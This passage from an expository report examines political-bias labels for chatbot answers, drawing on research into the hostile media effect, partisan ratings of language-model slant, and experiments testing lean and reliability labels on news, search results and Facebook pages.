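Using several checkers could also help. If three checkers were each right 90 percent of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote on the original 1,000 answers would catch about 49 of the 50 one-sided ones and wrongly flag about 27 others. About 65 percent of the flags would be correct. But language models tend to make the same mistakes, as Yang and Menczer's correlations suggest, so the real gain would be smaller.

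### True answers that look partisan

An accurate answer will look partisan whenever one party disputes the facts. A chatbot that attributes recent global warming mainly to human activity agrees with most Democratic politicians and contradicts some Republican ones. A grader that compares the answer with the two parties' positions will score it as left-leaning. If the label then lists the view that warming is natural as an omission, it will present an error as a missing perspective.

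This can affect graders as well as answers. In Wenzel Neves and colleagues' American sample, Media Bias/Fact Check's credibility ratings correlated at 0.72 with Democrats' trust in the same outlets and at −0.47 with Republicans'. A model that learned to agree with the experts would seem to side with Democrats even if it had no political preference. Wenzel Neves and colleagues suggest this may explain part of the apparent left lean. A conservative could reply that the experts lean left, and these correlations can't show whether that is true. The parties disagree much more about which outlets to trust than about which way those outlets lean. When the models rated lean rather than credibility, their ratings correlated almost as well with Republicans' views (0.67 to 0.70) as with Democrats' (0.72 to 0.76).

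Training may have a similar effect. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* cites a 2024 study by Fulay and colleagues in which training models to be truthful made them lean left, and treats this as a reason to correct the lean afterward. Correcting tone and emphasis is sensible, but a correction that also changed the model's factual claims would make it less reliable.

A labeler should therefore check accuracy first and judge lean only on questions the evidence leaves open. What an answer says about the cause of global warming would not count toward its lean, but what it says about closing coal plants early would, because people who accept the same science disagree about costs and jobs. On the wage question, however, economists disagree about how many jobs a large increase would eliminate, so an answer that confidently predicted no losses would favor one side of a factual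 dispute. Checking accuracy is also not enough because, as Stray points out, true facts can be used to deceive. Every sentence in the wage answer could be true, and the answer would still leave out the main objection.

### A badge or a sentence

The label for the wage answer could be a badge reading "Lean Left" or a sentence noting an omission, such as "This answer does not mention that a $20 minimum might reduce hiring." The sentence could instead name the favored value, such as "This answer gives more weight to low earners' pay than to the number of jobs."

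A badge is quick to read, and software can count badges, so a rater could report how many of a chatbot's answers leaned each way last month. But a badge gives the reader nothing to check. Someone who sees "Lean Left" on the wage answer doesn't learn what the answer omits, and someone who sees "Center" may assume it omits nothing. AllSides' *Media Bias* warns that even a Center outlet "may still omit important perspectives".

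A reader can check the sentence about hiring against the answer in a few seconds. This makes false alarms less harmful, because a reader who can see that the answer does discuss hiring will ignore the label. The sentence also gives the missing argument, so the user doesn't have to ask for it. This kind of label works for the bicycle-helmet question, where a left-right badge would be blank, and in countries where "left" means something else.

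A label written as a sentence can go wrong in more ways, though, because the software has to identify the particular omission and describe it fairly. The Klan note shows how badly a clumsy description can turn out. The software also has to limit how many omissions it lists. The wage answer also leaves out tax credits, regional prices and automation, and a label that listed every omission would soon be longer than the answer. A labeler could set a rule, such as naming only the strongest missing argument that a large share of the public would expect to see.

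The two formats can be combined, as in the Los Angeles Times' Insights, which shows readers both a category and a text with other views. A labeler could also show only the sentence and keep the category for its own statistics. But if the software can write a good sentence about what is missing, the chatbot's developer could have the chatbot add that point to its answer instead. A separate label makes more sense when it comes from an outside rater who can't change the answer, or when the user asked for one side and might later forget having done so.

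## Why partisans see bias in the same text

If people check the automated graders, someone has to choose which people, because readers with different politics see different amounts of bias in the same words. Opposing partisans often each see the same coverage as biased against their own side, which psychologists call the hostile media effect. So when a survey asks the public how slanted an article or a chatbot answer is, the results depend on who responds as well as on the text.

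### The Beirut experiment

*The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) first describes a telephone survey of 160 registered voters, conducted three days before the 1980 US presidential election. Sixty-six percent said the media had generally been fair. Among those who saw favoritism, 89 percent thought it went against their own candidate. The pattern disappeared when the researchers showed Carter and Reagan supporters specific newspaper and magazine articles after the election. Few of these people felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the campaign.

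Vallone and colleagues needed a subject that people cared about more. In September 1982, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Beirut refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila, shortly after Israeli troops had moved into West Beirut. American television networks asked how much responsibility Israel bore. Over the next six weeks, the researchers recruited 144 Stanford students, some of them through pro-Arab and pro-Israeli student associations. Sixty-eight were generally pro-Israeli, 27 were pro-Arab, and 49 were neutral or had mixed feelings. The students watched the same 36 minutes of network news, usually in mixed groups of six to 12, and then answered questions about it.

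| Average answer | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favor) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| References to Israel that were favorable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| References to Israel that were unfavorable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers who would become more negative toward Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

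The pro-Israeli students thought the news was biased against Israel, and the pro-Arab students thought it was biased in Israel's favor. The researchers didn't analyze the broadcasts, so we don't know whether either group was right. The neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students. Vallone and colleagues warn against taking this as proof that the pro-Israeli students were right, since American opinion had generally favored Israel and students who called themselves neutral may have shared that sympathy. Only the less knowledgeable neutral students saw a bias against Israel. Those who knew as much as the typical partisan gave answers about midway between the two camps.

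Among partisans, the students who considered themselves better informed saw more bias against their own side. This makes sense if they knew more facts that the news had left out. But they also tended to care more, so the experiment can't cleanly separate the effect of knowledge from that of emotion.

### How large the effect is

Researchers have since found the effect with news about genetically modified food, research on primates and a strike at the delivery company UPS. They have also found it in Singapore, where the government regulates the press. In a 2015 review of three decades of this work, Perloff counted scores of experiments and surveys that extended the original finding.

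In 2011, Hansen and Kim pooled 34 studies and found an average correlation of 0.296, a moderate effect. In a 2020 master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *The Hostile Media Effect*, Krismer objects that they combined experiments with surveys about news coverage in general. A survey respondent who says the news favors the other party may watch news that does. Some of the pooled studies also measured how much bias people saw without asking which side it favored.

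Krismer kept only experiments in which opposed groups rated the same material on a scale that ran from favoring one side to favoring the other. This left 23 studies with 46 results. On average, the two groups' ratings were 0.67 standard deviations apart (95 percent confidence interval 0.42 to 0.93). Hansen and Kim's correlation converts to a gap of about 0.62, so the stricter selection hardly changed the estimate.

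If ratings follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.67 means that in about 68 percent of random pairs with one person from each side, each person will see the text as less friendly to their own side than the other person does. With no effect, this would happen in half the pairs.

The gap in the Beirut experiment was 2.24, the largest of Krismer's 46 results. Later studies found smaller effects on average, but the next-oldest study in the analysis dates from 2001, so the Beirut experiment contributes a lot to the downward trend. A few results were close to zero, and one was clearly in the opposite direction. The Beirut figures probably show how committed people react to news about their own cause, and readers with mild opinions on an issue such as zoning will react less.

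### Three explanations

The earlier chatbot answer in favor of a $20 minimum wage included both the promise of higher pay and the concession that some small businesses might struggle. A union organizer and a restaurant owner could both call it biased for any of three reasons.

- **Selective recall:** the owner remembers the sentence about higher pay and forgets the one about small businesses, while the organizer does the opposite.
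- **Selective categorization:** both remember the sentence about small businesses, but the organizer takes it as a point for employers and the owner takes it as a brush-off.
- **Different standards:** both agree on what the answer says for each side, but the organizer thinks it gives employers' worries too much space and the owner thinks it gives them too little.

In the Washington Post, Ross used colors to illustrate how partisans apply different standards. If one person thinks the world is black and another thinks it is white, both will say that someone who calls it gray is biased.

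The students in the Beirut study seem to have differed in both their standards and their perceptions. The two sides watched the same tape but reported very different shares of favorable and unfavorable references. When Vallone and colleagues statistically adjusted for these reports, the two sides still disagreed about whether the coverage was fair. The researchers could not tell whether the students had remembered different parts of the tape or had interpreted the same parts differently.

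Schmitt, Gunther and Liebhart (2004) tested all three explanations on 87 supporters and 63 opponents of genetically modified food. They found signs of selective categorization and of different standards, but only selective categorization appeared to account for the hostile media effect. The study covered one dispute and 150 participants, and different standards may well matter more when people argue about a war.

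A rater's options depend on why partisans see bias in the same text. If they merely forgot the parts that favor their side, it would be enough to require them to quote the text, as Ad Fontes does with its analysts. Quoting helps less if the organizer and the owner cite the same sentence as evidence for opposite conclusions. Written rules for counting such a sentence can narrow the disagreement, but then the rating depends on whoever wrote the rules.

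### When both sides see the same slant

The original hostile media effect concerns coverage that most outsiders would consider balanced. Much of the news isn't balanced, so in 2001 Gunther and colleagues introduced the relative hostile media effect, in which both sides agree on the direction of a slant, but the side the coverage is slanted against sees more of it.

In AllSides' blind survey, every political group rated CNBC's text left of center on average, but conservatives placed it much further left than liberals did.

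In all three online experiments in Feldman's *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* (2011), audiences recognized that opinionated news programs were more biased than ordinary news, but those who agreed with a program saw less bias in it, especially in its host. So partisans may overlook some slant in the programs they like, as well as imagine it in the ones they don't.

Krismer found an average gap between the two groups of 0.83 for the original version and 0.35 for the relative one, but the difference was not statistically significant. Part of it may come from how Krismer sorted the results. Krismer classified a result as the original version if the two groups' averages fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint, and a large gap is more likely to straddle the midpoint than a small one.

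Arithmetic with the Beirut ratings helps show how the two versions are connected. The partisan averages, 2.9 and 6.7, lie 1.9 points on either side of 4.8. Suppose each side always shifts its rating 1.9 points toward seeing hostility. A fair broadcast, at 5, would get ratings of 3.1 and 6.9. A broadcast slanted one point against Israel, at 4, would get 2.1 and 5.9, so each side would still see bias against itself. The two sides would agree on the direction of the slant only if it were larger than 1.9 points.

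On these assumptions, complaints from both sides show only that any slant is not very large. They don't prove that the coverage is fair, as editors sometimes say they do. Agreement between the two sides about the direction of a slant is better evidence, because one side has to admit that the text favors it.

### The name above the article

Readers also judge an article by who published it. In 2007, Ariyanto, Hornsey and Gallois reported an experiment in which Indonesian students read the same article under different newspapers' names. Students thought it was biased against Christians when it carried a Muslim newspaper's name, and against Muslims when it carried a Christian newspaper's name. Baum and Gussin found a similar effect with election news in the United States. Liberals saw more hostility than conservatives did in a report attributed to Fox News, and conservatives saw more when the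 same report was attributed to CNN.

Gallup/Knight Foundation's *NewsLens 2020* (2020) describes a larger test with real articles. During the 2020 presidential campaign, 1,550 people used a website that offered about 100 articles a day from 11 outlets, and they rated articles from one to five stars for trust or quality. Gallup randomly chose which users could see the outlets' names. For the others, it removed every mention of the outlet, including any in the body of the article.

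| Readers and outlets | Name shown | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats rating liberal outlets | 4.25 | 4.15 |
| Democrats rating conservative outlets | 2.67 | 3.48 |
| Republicans rating liberal outlets | 3.55 | 4.05 |
| Republicans rating conservative outlets | 3.99 | 4.13 |

On average, partisans who saw the outlets' names rated friendly outlets 1.37 stars higher than hostile ones, compared with 0.51 stars for partisans who didn't see the names. The names accounted for 0.86 stars of the gap, or about 63 percent. Seeing them lowered ratings of hostile outlets but hardly raised ratings of friendly ones. Without names, Republicans rated liberal and conservative articles almost equally.

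The users had volunteered through an open online campaign, so they may not resemble other readers. But an earlier run in 2017, with people from Gallup's regular survey panel, had similar results. Hiding the outlets' names reduced the difference between ratings of friendly and hostile outlets from 2.41 stars to 1.04 among Democrats and from 1.56 to 0.53 among Republicans.

These ratings measure trust or quality rather than political lean. The gap that remained after Gallup hid the outlets' names could have several causes. Readers may have recognized an outlet's politics from its wording, or one side's articles may have been better. The names affected what people read much less than how they rated it. When the names were visible, 36 of every 100 articles that partisans opened came from friendly outlets, 33 from neutral ones and 31 from hostile ones.

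### When the author is a machine

Readers might be less likely to suspect bias in a machine than in a journalist. In *Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?*, Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues (2025) cite several studies, including one by Cloudy and colleagues (2023), in which people thought automated news was freer of political bias and personal prejudice. Zoizner and colleagues therefore expected Americans to like AI news less than news from their own side but more than news from the other side.

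Researchers showed 2,011 Americans five pairs of invented social media posts with news headlines. The posts came from Fox News, MSNBC, CBS News or a fictitious outlet called "AI News", which supposedly published stories without human involvement. Some posts also named a human author or said AI had generated the article. For each pair, respondents chose the post they trusted more and the one they would rather read.

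Respondents strongly preferred their own side's outlets, as expected. But they judged AI news as negatively as news from the other side, regardless of the subject or their general opinion of AI.

This is consistent with the finding that people consider AI impartial, because a reader may believe that a machine has no political motive and still expect it to get the facts wrong. Respondents had also never heard of "AI News", and they would have trusted an unfamiliar brand less whatever its name. Their choices show that a reputation for neutrality isn't enough to make readers choose a source, but they don't measure how much bias people saw.

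People may also be more likely to see hostile bias in a text when they think many others will read it. Krismer includes an experiment by Gunther and Schmitt with a text about genetically modified food. The gap between supporters and opponents was 0.81 standard deviations when they presented the text as a newspaper article, but only 0.12 when they presented it as a student essay. One explanation is that partisans worry about how a newspaper will affect other people's opinions. Across all the studies, the gap was 0.71 for texts with a wide audience and 0.20 for the rest, but the second figure comes from five results in three studies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

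A chatbot answer usually has one reader, like a student essay, but the user may assume that millions of people get the same answer. If partisans see more hostility in a text because they think it reaches many people, users who think the answer is for them alone will see less. A researcher could test this by telling half of a group that a chatbot wrote the answer only for them and the other half that everyone who asks gets the same answer.

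Choosing a text may also affect whether readers see bias in it. In an experiment Mende presented in 2008, opposing groups each saw bias against their own side in a balanced article they had to read, but their judgments did not differ significantly when they had picked the article themselves. Chatbot users only partly choose what they read, since they pick the question but not the answer.

### What Americans see in chatbot answers

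Sean Westwood of Dartmouth and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford tested how partisans judge chatbots. They put 30 political questions, on subjects such as school vouchers and birthright citizenship, to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, 2025). Then 10,007 Americans compared the answers head to head without knowing which model had written which, making 180,126 evaluations, or about 18 each (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025).

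On 18 of the 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw a left slant in nearly all the models' answers. Republicans saw a left slant in the models of all eight companies and Democrats in those of seven, but Republicans thought the slant was stronger. Respondents rated OpenAI's models the most slanted, at about four times the slant of Google's. Average ratings of the Google and DeepSeek models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

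One answer about the death penalty, from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba, supported abolition on the grounds that it would promote fairness and respect for life. The answer left out victims' families and the possibility that executions deter crime, and respondents rated it as left-leaning. A Google model's answer included strong arguments for both sides and noted that states remain divided.

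These results fit the relative version of the hostile media effect, because Democrats and Republicans agreed that the answers leaned left, but Republicans saw a larger slant. Under the original version, Democrats would have complained that the answers leaned right. The effect should make Democrats less likely to notice a left slant, so the fact that they noticed one is fairly strong evidence that the answers favored positions Americans associate with the left. If both sides shift their ratings as in the Beirut arithmetic, the actual slant is probably between their two estimates.

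Hiding the models' names mattered for this result. xAI's models had the second-strongest perceived left slant, even though the company's owner, Elon Musk, campaigns against "woke" AI. If respondents had known an answer came from xAI, they might have expected it to lean right and perceived it that way. But hiding the names doesn't remove every expectation, because someone who thinks all AI leans left could apply that belief to an unnamed model.

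Westwood, Grimmer and Hall also argue that respondents were not just mistaking facts for bias, because most of the questions were about values and people in both parties saw the slant. This argument is convincing for the death penalty but would be less convincing for a question about vaccine safety. Hall told Harrison that just sounding like someone who deals only in facts might seem biased to people, and the researchers plan to test questions where the facts are clear.

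Hall's essay *AI's Political Architecture* describes a later run with the major models available by late summer 2025. This time respondents rated Grok the furthest left. Republicans again saw more left slant than Democrats did. Democrats saw left slant in three of the five models shown, so the parties did not fully agree on direction.

Democrats and Republicans each gave answers that favored their own party higher ratings than the other party did, but both parties and independents gave their highest quality ratings to answers that respondents had scored as unslanted. Hall concludes that people want neutral answers rather than an echo of their own views. If the same people judged slant and quality, the result could be partly circular, because someone who likes an answer has less reason to call it slanted.

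### Who gets a vote

Letting users vote on how biased chatbots are would be the simplest way to rate them, but the Beirut experiment shows how the result could depend on who votes. If the 144 students had voted, the average would have been 3.9, a moderate bias against Israel. If 68 of them had been pro-Arab and 27 pro-Israeli, and each group's average rating had stayed the same, the same tape would have been rated 5.0, or perfectly fair.

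An open vote would probably be worse than this, because people choose whether to take part. In the Beirut experiment, the people who knew and cared most about the dispute saw the most hostility, and such people are also the most likely to vote. A campaign group could also send its supporters to vote, and adding more voters doesn't help if they come from the same side.

Gallup tested how well a crowd's rating of an article predicts another reader's rating. Gallup/Knight Foundation reports that in 2020 a new reader's rating rose by about half a star for each star in the crowd's average. When the crowd contained nobody from the reader's own party, the rise was 0.19 stars, and in 2017 it was practically zero. Some of the drop may come from having fewer ratings to average. Even so, a crowd's score is a much weaker predictor of a reader's rating when the crowd doesn't share the reader's politics.

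Giving each political group equal weight, as AllSides does in its blind survey, solves the problem of turnout. In the Beirut example, equal weighting gives 4.5 whichever group is larger. But it doesn't fully cancel out partisanship if one side reacts more strongly than the other. In the 2020 NewsLens ratings, with Democrats and Republicans weighted equally, liberal outlets average 4.10 stars and conservative outlets 3.81 when the outlets' names are hidden, compared with 3.90 and 3.33 when the names are shown. Showing the names roughly doubled the conservative outlets' disadvantage, because Democrats marked down conservative outlets more than Republicans marked down liberal ones.

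A panel should therefore be both balanced and blind. A separate survey like the one Westwood, Grimmer and Hall ran can be both, but a panel inside a chatbot's own app can't be blind, because users can see which product they are using. Hall told Harrison that running such surveys regularly is too expensive for now. Models aren't yet an adequate substitute for the panel. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that automated grades of political bias often diverge from people's.

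Panelists must also all judge the same answers. Törnberg and Schimmel found that chatbots tend to move toward the views of users who reveal their politics. If a conservative gets a right-leaning answer and a progressive gets a left-leaning one, both may call their own answer fair, and even a perfectly balanced vote would then rate the chatbot as neutral. The Beirut researchers avoided this problem by showing everyone the same tape. Thumbs-up ratings don't avoid it, because each user rates a different answer.

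## What labels do to news readers

Even a rating from a balanced, blind panel must be useful to the people who see it. Researchers have tested whether lean labels change how people judge and choose news articles, search results and Facebook pages. They have run similar tests of reliability labels. Most of the news experiments used American participants.

### Reading an article with a lean label

*Political bias indicators and perceptions of news* (Bruchmann, Vincent and Folks, 2023) tested whether readers discount an article because of its label. The study used labels from NoBias, a company whose browser extension marks articles with a blue, red or purple paw print for left, right or center. In the first experiment, 394 Americans each read one of three articles with little political content, such as one about seaweed on Florida beaches. The researchers made every article look as if it came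 from the Quad City Times, a small Midwestern newspaper, and randomly gave it a left, right or center label or no label.

The labels had no detectable effect on how much bias readers saw or which way they thought it leaned. Liberals rated articles with a right-leaning label as less credible than articles with no label. But the overall effect of the labels on liberals' ratings was not statistically significant, and conservatives' ratings didn't depend on the label.

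Readers also rated the label's accuracy, giving the center label 5.12 out of 7, the left-leaning one 4.35 and the right-leaning one 4.29. NoBias's software had classed all three articles as center, so readers seem to have judged the article for themselves and then rated the label against their own judgment.

The second experiment used slanted articles on subjects such as a Louisiana abortion law, and the researchers analyzed answers from 533 people. Some readers saw a label with the article's true lean, some saw a false center label and some saw no label. The labels again didn't change how much bias readers saw in the articles. A correct label also didn't lower the credibility of the left-leaning articles, which readers rated 4.86 out of 7 with the label and 4.84 without one. The false center label raised that rating to 5.19. Critics of bias charts worry about this sort of misplaced trust,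 though it didn't occur with the right-leaning articles.

Some labels changed which way readers thought an article leaned. On a scale from 1 (very conservative bias) to 7 (very liberal bias), liberals rated unlabeled articles 4.05 and articles with a center label 4.54. Conservatives rated unlabeled articles 4.91 and correctly labeled ones 4.45. Both changes made the articles seem less hostile to the reader's own side, so labels might slightly weaken the hostile media effect. But these were two of several comparisons, and the center label was false.

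NoBias paid for the research but had no part in its design or analysis. The results were not what a label maker would want, so the funding gives little reason to doubt them. The participants are a bigger concern because they came from MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, where researchers have complained of growing inattention. People who click through without reading can't respond to a label, so their presence makes any effect look smaller. The labels also described the newspaper as "very credible", which may have offset some of the suspicion that a left or right label would otherwise have caused.

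Attentive readers may overlook labels too. *The effect of news labels on perceived credibility* (Peacock, Masullo and Stroud, 2022) reports two online experiments in which labels on news stories drew little attention and did not affect credibility. Readers remembered a label better when it explained what type of story they were reading, which a bare "Lean Left" does not do.

### Choosing what to read

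Readers who choose their own articles can use labels to avoid some of them. *To label or not to label* (Gao, Xiao et al., 2018) studied how stance labels, which mark an article's political side, affect which articles people select and what they think of them. The Wall Street Journal's Blue Feed, Red Feed page similarly separated liberal and conservative posts, and was meant to help people explore opposing opinions. The experiment suggested that such labels may instead intensify selective exposure.

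The stance labels also made fake news articles look more trustworthy and could make them seem less extreme. Perhaps placing a hoax on the political spectrum makes it look like ordinary partisan news. Credibility labels did little to reduce selective exposure or help people recognize fake news.

Bruchmann and colleagues asked participants in their second experiment how likely they would be to choose each kind of article if they used a lean label in the future.

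| Likelihood of choosing (1 to 7) | Left-leaning | Center | Right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 4.55 | 4.99 | 3.73 |
| Conservatives | 4.08 | 5.26 | 5.17 |

Based on these answers, Bruchmann and colleagues see a risk that labels will make people's reading more partisan. Liberals and conservatives both preferred their own side's articles to the other side's, but liberals preferred center articles to left-leaning ones, and conservatives rated center and right-leaning articles about equally. The researchers also didn't ask people what they would choose without labels, and many people can already tell Fox News from MSNBC. The answers therefore show how people think they would use labels, but not that labels would change what they read.

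### Stance labels on search results

A label on a search result is the closest precedent for a per-answer label, because it describes a single text that appears in reply to a query. In *Explaining Search Result Stances to Opinionated People*, Wu, Draws and colleagues (2023) recruited 203 people with strong opinions on atheism, intellectual property rights or school uniforms. They asked participants to imagine wanting to read up on the subject after a friend had raised it over dinner. The mock search engine had 21 results on each subject: seven against, seven neutral and seven in favor. One group saw plain results, a second saw a stance label beside each result, and a third saw both the labels and highlights on the words the software had based them on.

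Wu and colleagues measured the variety of each person's clicks with the Shannon index, which is 0 if all the clicks go to one stance and about 1.1 if they are split evenly among the three. When the ranking was balanced, the average index was 0.24 with plain results and at least 0.55 with labels. Labels also raised the index when the ranking was slanted against the participant's opinion, though by less. The highlighted words had no detectable additional effect. Participants' opinions changed by about the same amount with or without labels.

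This need not contradict the experiment by Gao and colleagues, because the index doesn't measure whose side people read. Someone who opens three neutral pages scores 0, while someone who opens two pages they agree with and one neutral page scores 0.64 without reading anything from the other side. The balanced ranking put neutral results in the top four places, and people who saw no labels clicked mostly on those. Labels led people to click fewer neutral results and more that took a side.

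In *Navigating the Thin Line* (Cau and Tintarev, 2024), a follow-up with 257 people, participants who saw labels clicked on fewer neutral results and more results that confirmed their opinion. A label can therefore increase both the variety of what someone reads and the share of it they already agree with. This isn't always bad. All the rankings in this study were tilted against the participant's opinion, some of them strongly, so people who looked for their own side were partly correcting the tilt.

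The follow-up's main result was also weaker. The index averaged 0.43 with labels and 0.32 without. The difference had a p-value of 0.026, which did not meet the threshold of about 0.006 that Cau and Tintarev had set because they were running eight tests. They then found that 49 participants, or 19 percent, had not clicked on any result. When they excluded these people, the labels had a significant effect.

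Wu and colleagues had excluded people who clicked nothing from the start, but this can distort a comparison because labels may influence who clicks. One participant who clicked nothing complained that many results were "labelled as 'Against' already". Someone who leaves after seeing such labels has learned which side the results take without reading any arguments. Labels probably weren't the main reason people left, though, since more of those who left the strongly tilted pages had seen unlabeled results than labeled ones.

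Rieger, Draws and colleagues (2024), in *Nudges to Mitigate Confirmation Bias during Web Search on Debated Topics*, put a warning on search results that matched the user's opinion. It warned of confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. In the first experiment, with 282 people, the software also hid these results until the user clicked to show them, and people opened fewer of them.

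The second experiment, with 307 people, tested the warning and the hiding separately. The warning alone reduced clicks on results that matched people's views, but not when the researchers attached it to results at random, so people seem to have read it and decided whether it applied. Hiding results reduced clicks on them even when the researchers chose them at random, probably because opening them took more effort. Rieger and colleagues conclude that hiding results risks manipulating people, while the warning leaves the choice to them.

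The strongest evidence that lean labels can protect people's opinions comes from *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (Epstein, Robertson and colleagues, 2017), which reports three experiments with a total of 3,600 people in 39 countries. Participants read short biographies of David Cameron and Ed Miliband, the rivals in Britain's 2015 election, and said whom they would vote for. They then spent up to 15 minutes using a mock search engine with 30 real web pages, 15 favoring each candidate, and voted again. For some participants, the search engine ranked all the pages favoring one candidate first.

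With no labels, the number of votes for the favored candidate rose by 39.0 percent. A banner warning that the ranking favored that candidate reduced the rise to 22.1 percent. Adding a label beside each result to show which candidate it favored cut the rise further, to 13.8 percent. People who saw these alerts also spent more time on lower-ranked results.

The alerts may have worked so well because many participants knew little about the candidates and had no firm opinion to defend, whereas Wu and colleagues deliberately recruited people with firm opinions. The banner also warned people that the ranking was biased, which is more pointed than a stance label. This may have mattered, because in the experiments with alerts, people who noticed the bias were less swayed by it, but in those without alerts, they were more swayed. Perhaps someone who notices unprompted that most of the top results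 favor Cameron takes this as a sign that he is the better candidate.

Even the detailed labels left about a third of the effect in place. Only alternating the two candidates' pages removed it completely. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an answer that gives both sides, which would need no label.

### Reliability labels in surveys

Reliability labels have a clearer effect on what people believe, at least while they are looking at them. Gallup/Knight Foundation's *Assessing the Effect of News Source Ratings on News Content* (2018) describes an experiment with 2,010 US adults. Each person saw six true headlines from reliable sources and six false ones from unreliable sources. One group saw each headline with only a picture, the source and a short summary. A second group also saw NewsGuard's rating of the source, green for reliable or red for unreliable. A third saw the rating and could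 click to read the reasons for it. Gallup told the groups that saw ratings that experienced journalists had made them.

Green labels on true headlines raised their perceived accuracy from 3.03 to 3.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, and red labels on false headlines lowered theirs from 2.81 to 2.48. The share of true stories that people said they would read rose from 49.2 to 54.9 percent with a green label, and the share of false ones fell from 49.0 to 42.8 percent with a red label. Red labels affected both Democrats and Republicans, and had the largest effect on false headlines that suited the reader's own party.

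| Perceived accuracy of false headlines | No label | Red label |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, left-leaning headlines | 3.02 | 2.62 |
| Democrats, right-leaning headlines | 2.57 | 2.29 |
| Republicans, left-leaning headlines | 2.50 | 2.27 |
| Republicans, right-leaning headlines | 3.34 | 2.83 |

Even so, the label didn't overcome partisanship. Republicans found right-leaning false headlines with a red label (2.83) more believable than left-leaning false headlines with no label (2.50). Democrats rated left-leaning headlines with a red label about as accurate as right-leaning ones without one.

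Gallup also checked whether a false headline without a warning looks more believable when other false headlines have one. This effect would be a problem for any rater who can label only some of what people read. Two of the six false headlines were marked "not yet rated", and their perceived accuracy fell by 0.09 points.

The Knight Foundation funds NewsGuard, so it had an interest in the result. The design also favored the labels, because all the green headlines were true and all the red ones false, so people who followed the label were always right. Most did little more than that, since fewer than one in five clicked to see the reasons. But a smaller experiment, which a researcher described in Poynter (2018), had a similar result. In it, 350 adults who thought they were testing a news app saw stories from unfamiliar brands, and a negative credibility label generally made a story seem less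 credible.

### Reliability labels in people's own browsers

Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested NewsGuard's labels in everyday use. In May and June 2020, they asked a randomly chosen group of survey panel members to install the NewsGuard browser extension, which puts a green or red shield beside news links in search results and social media feeds. Across the whole study, 3,337 people completed both surveys, and 968 also shared their browsing records. Automated checks showed that 95 percent of those asked to install the extension did so, and 80 percent still had it running in the final week.

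After three to four weeks, the labels had not detectably changed the average reliability of the news people visited or the number of unreliable sites they opened. The estimates were precise enough to rule out all but very small average effects. The labels also did not change trust in the media or belief in false claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement.

Most participants had little room to improve. Before the experiment, their news averaged 87.6 out of 100 on NewsGuard's scale, and more than 65 percent had visited no unreliable sites in the previous two to three weeks. Aslett and colleagues therefore looked separately at the tenth of participants with the least reliable news. The labels raised this group's average score by 5.4 percent during the experiment and by 8.6 percent in the two weeks after July 1, when the extension's ratings became a paid service.

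The result is encouraging because the labels would be most useful to this group. But it covers only about 97 people, and the researchers looked for it after finding no overall effect. They suggest that the effect grew after the ratings disappeared because people were gradually learning which sources to avoid, but the growth could also be chance.

The Gallup and NewsGuard results differ less than they seem to. Gallup asked people about a headline with its label beside it. Aslett and colleagues used a survey without labels to ask about widely circulated claims that participants might have seen anywhere. A red shield can make someone doubt one story without changing what they believe about Covid-19.

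Reading habits also limit what a label can do. In Gallup's survey, people said they would read about an eighth fewer false stories when the stories had red labels. If red shields had the same effect on someone who opens 100 news pages a month, three of them from unreliable sites, the shields would prevent about 0.4 visits a month. The real effect would probably be smaller, because people have to notice the shield. The typical participant spent only a few seconds a day on Google's results pages, where many of the shields appeared.

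Experiments that assign an article measure how a label affects someone who is already reading. They can't detect selective exposure because participants don't choose what to read. Experiments that offer a choice can detect it, but participants choose from a short list with few distractions. Field experiments include people's habits and distractions, and are the best guide to what a label would achieve if a company released it. But when they find no effect, it is hard to tell whether people ignored the label, disbelieved it or seldom needed it.

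### Adding a way to act on the label

Braghieri, Levy and Trachtman (2025), in *Frictions in News Consumption*, went further by giving people an easy way to act on what they learned. Between January and April 2025, they ran a five-week experiment with American Facebook users who agreed to share which news pages they followed, about six on average. The researchers scored each outlet's slant from −1 (left) to +1 (right) by the politics of the Facebook users who shared its stories, and took its reliability from NewsGuard.

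Participants first estimated the average slant and reliability of the pages they followed, and were paid more for accurate answers. The correlation between estimated and actual values was 0.61 for slant but only 0.19 for reliability. Among people whose pages were unreliable on average, 31 percent thought those pages were highly reliable. Only 41 percent of people whose pages were highly reliable realized it.

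Part of the gap between the two correlations may come from the scores. Most participants' reliability averages were near the top of the scale, which makes a high correlation harder to get. NewsGuard also counts things that readers seldom check, such as whether a site discloses its owners. Still, it makes sense that slant is easier to perceive than reliability, since a reader can often notice slant in a story's wording but can't tell from one story how often the outlet corrects its mistakes.

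About a week later, the researchers randomly divided 2,186 participants into six groups. Three groups saw a page with two lists. One list had 12 news outlets they didn't follow, chosen to cover the political spectrum and to leave out unreliable sources. The other had up to 12 outlets they already followed. Participants could follow or unfollow each outlet on Facebook by clicking a button beside its name. The first of these groups saw only the lists, the second also saw slant ratings, and the third also saw reliability ratings. A fourth group got the reliability ratings without the buttons, and a control group got nothing. The researchers used the sixth group to test whether people were trying to please them.

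The table compares the effects with the control group. Slant here means how far a person's average lies from zero in either direction. The control group averaged 0.45 for slant and 86.5 out of 100 for reliability.

| What participants saw | Change in slant | Change in reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Follow buttons only | −0.055 | +0.5 (not significant) |
| Buttons and slant ratings | −0.049 | +0.1 (not significant) |
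| Buttons and reliability ratings | −0.069 | +2.5 |
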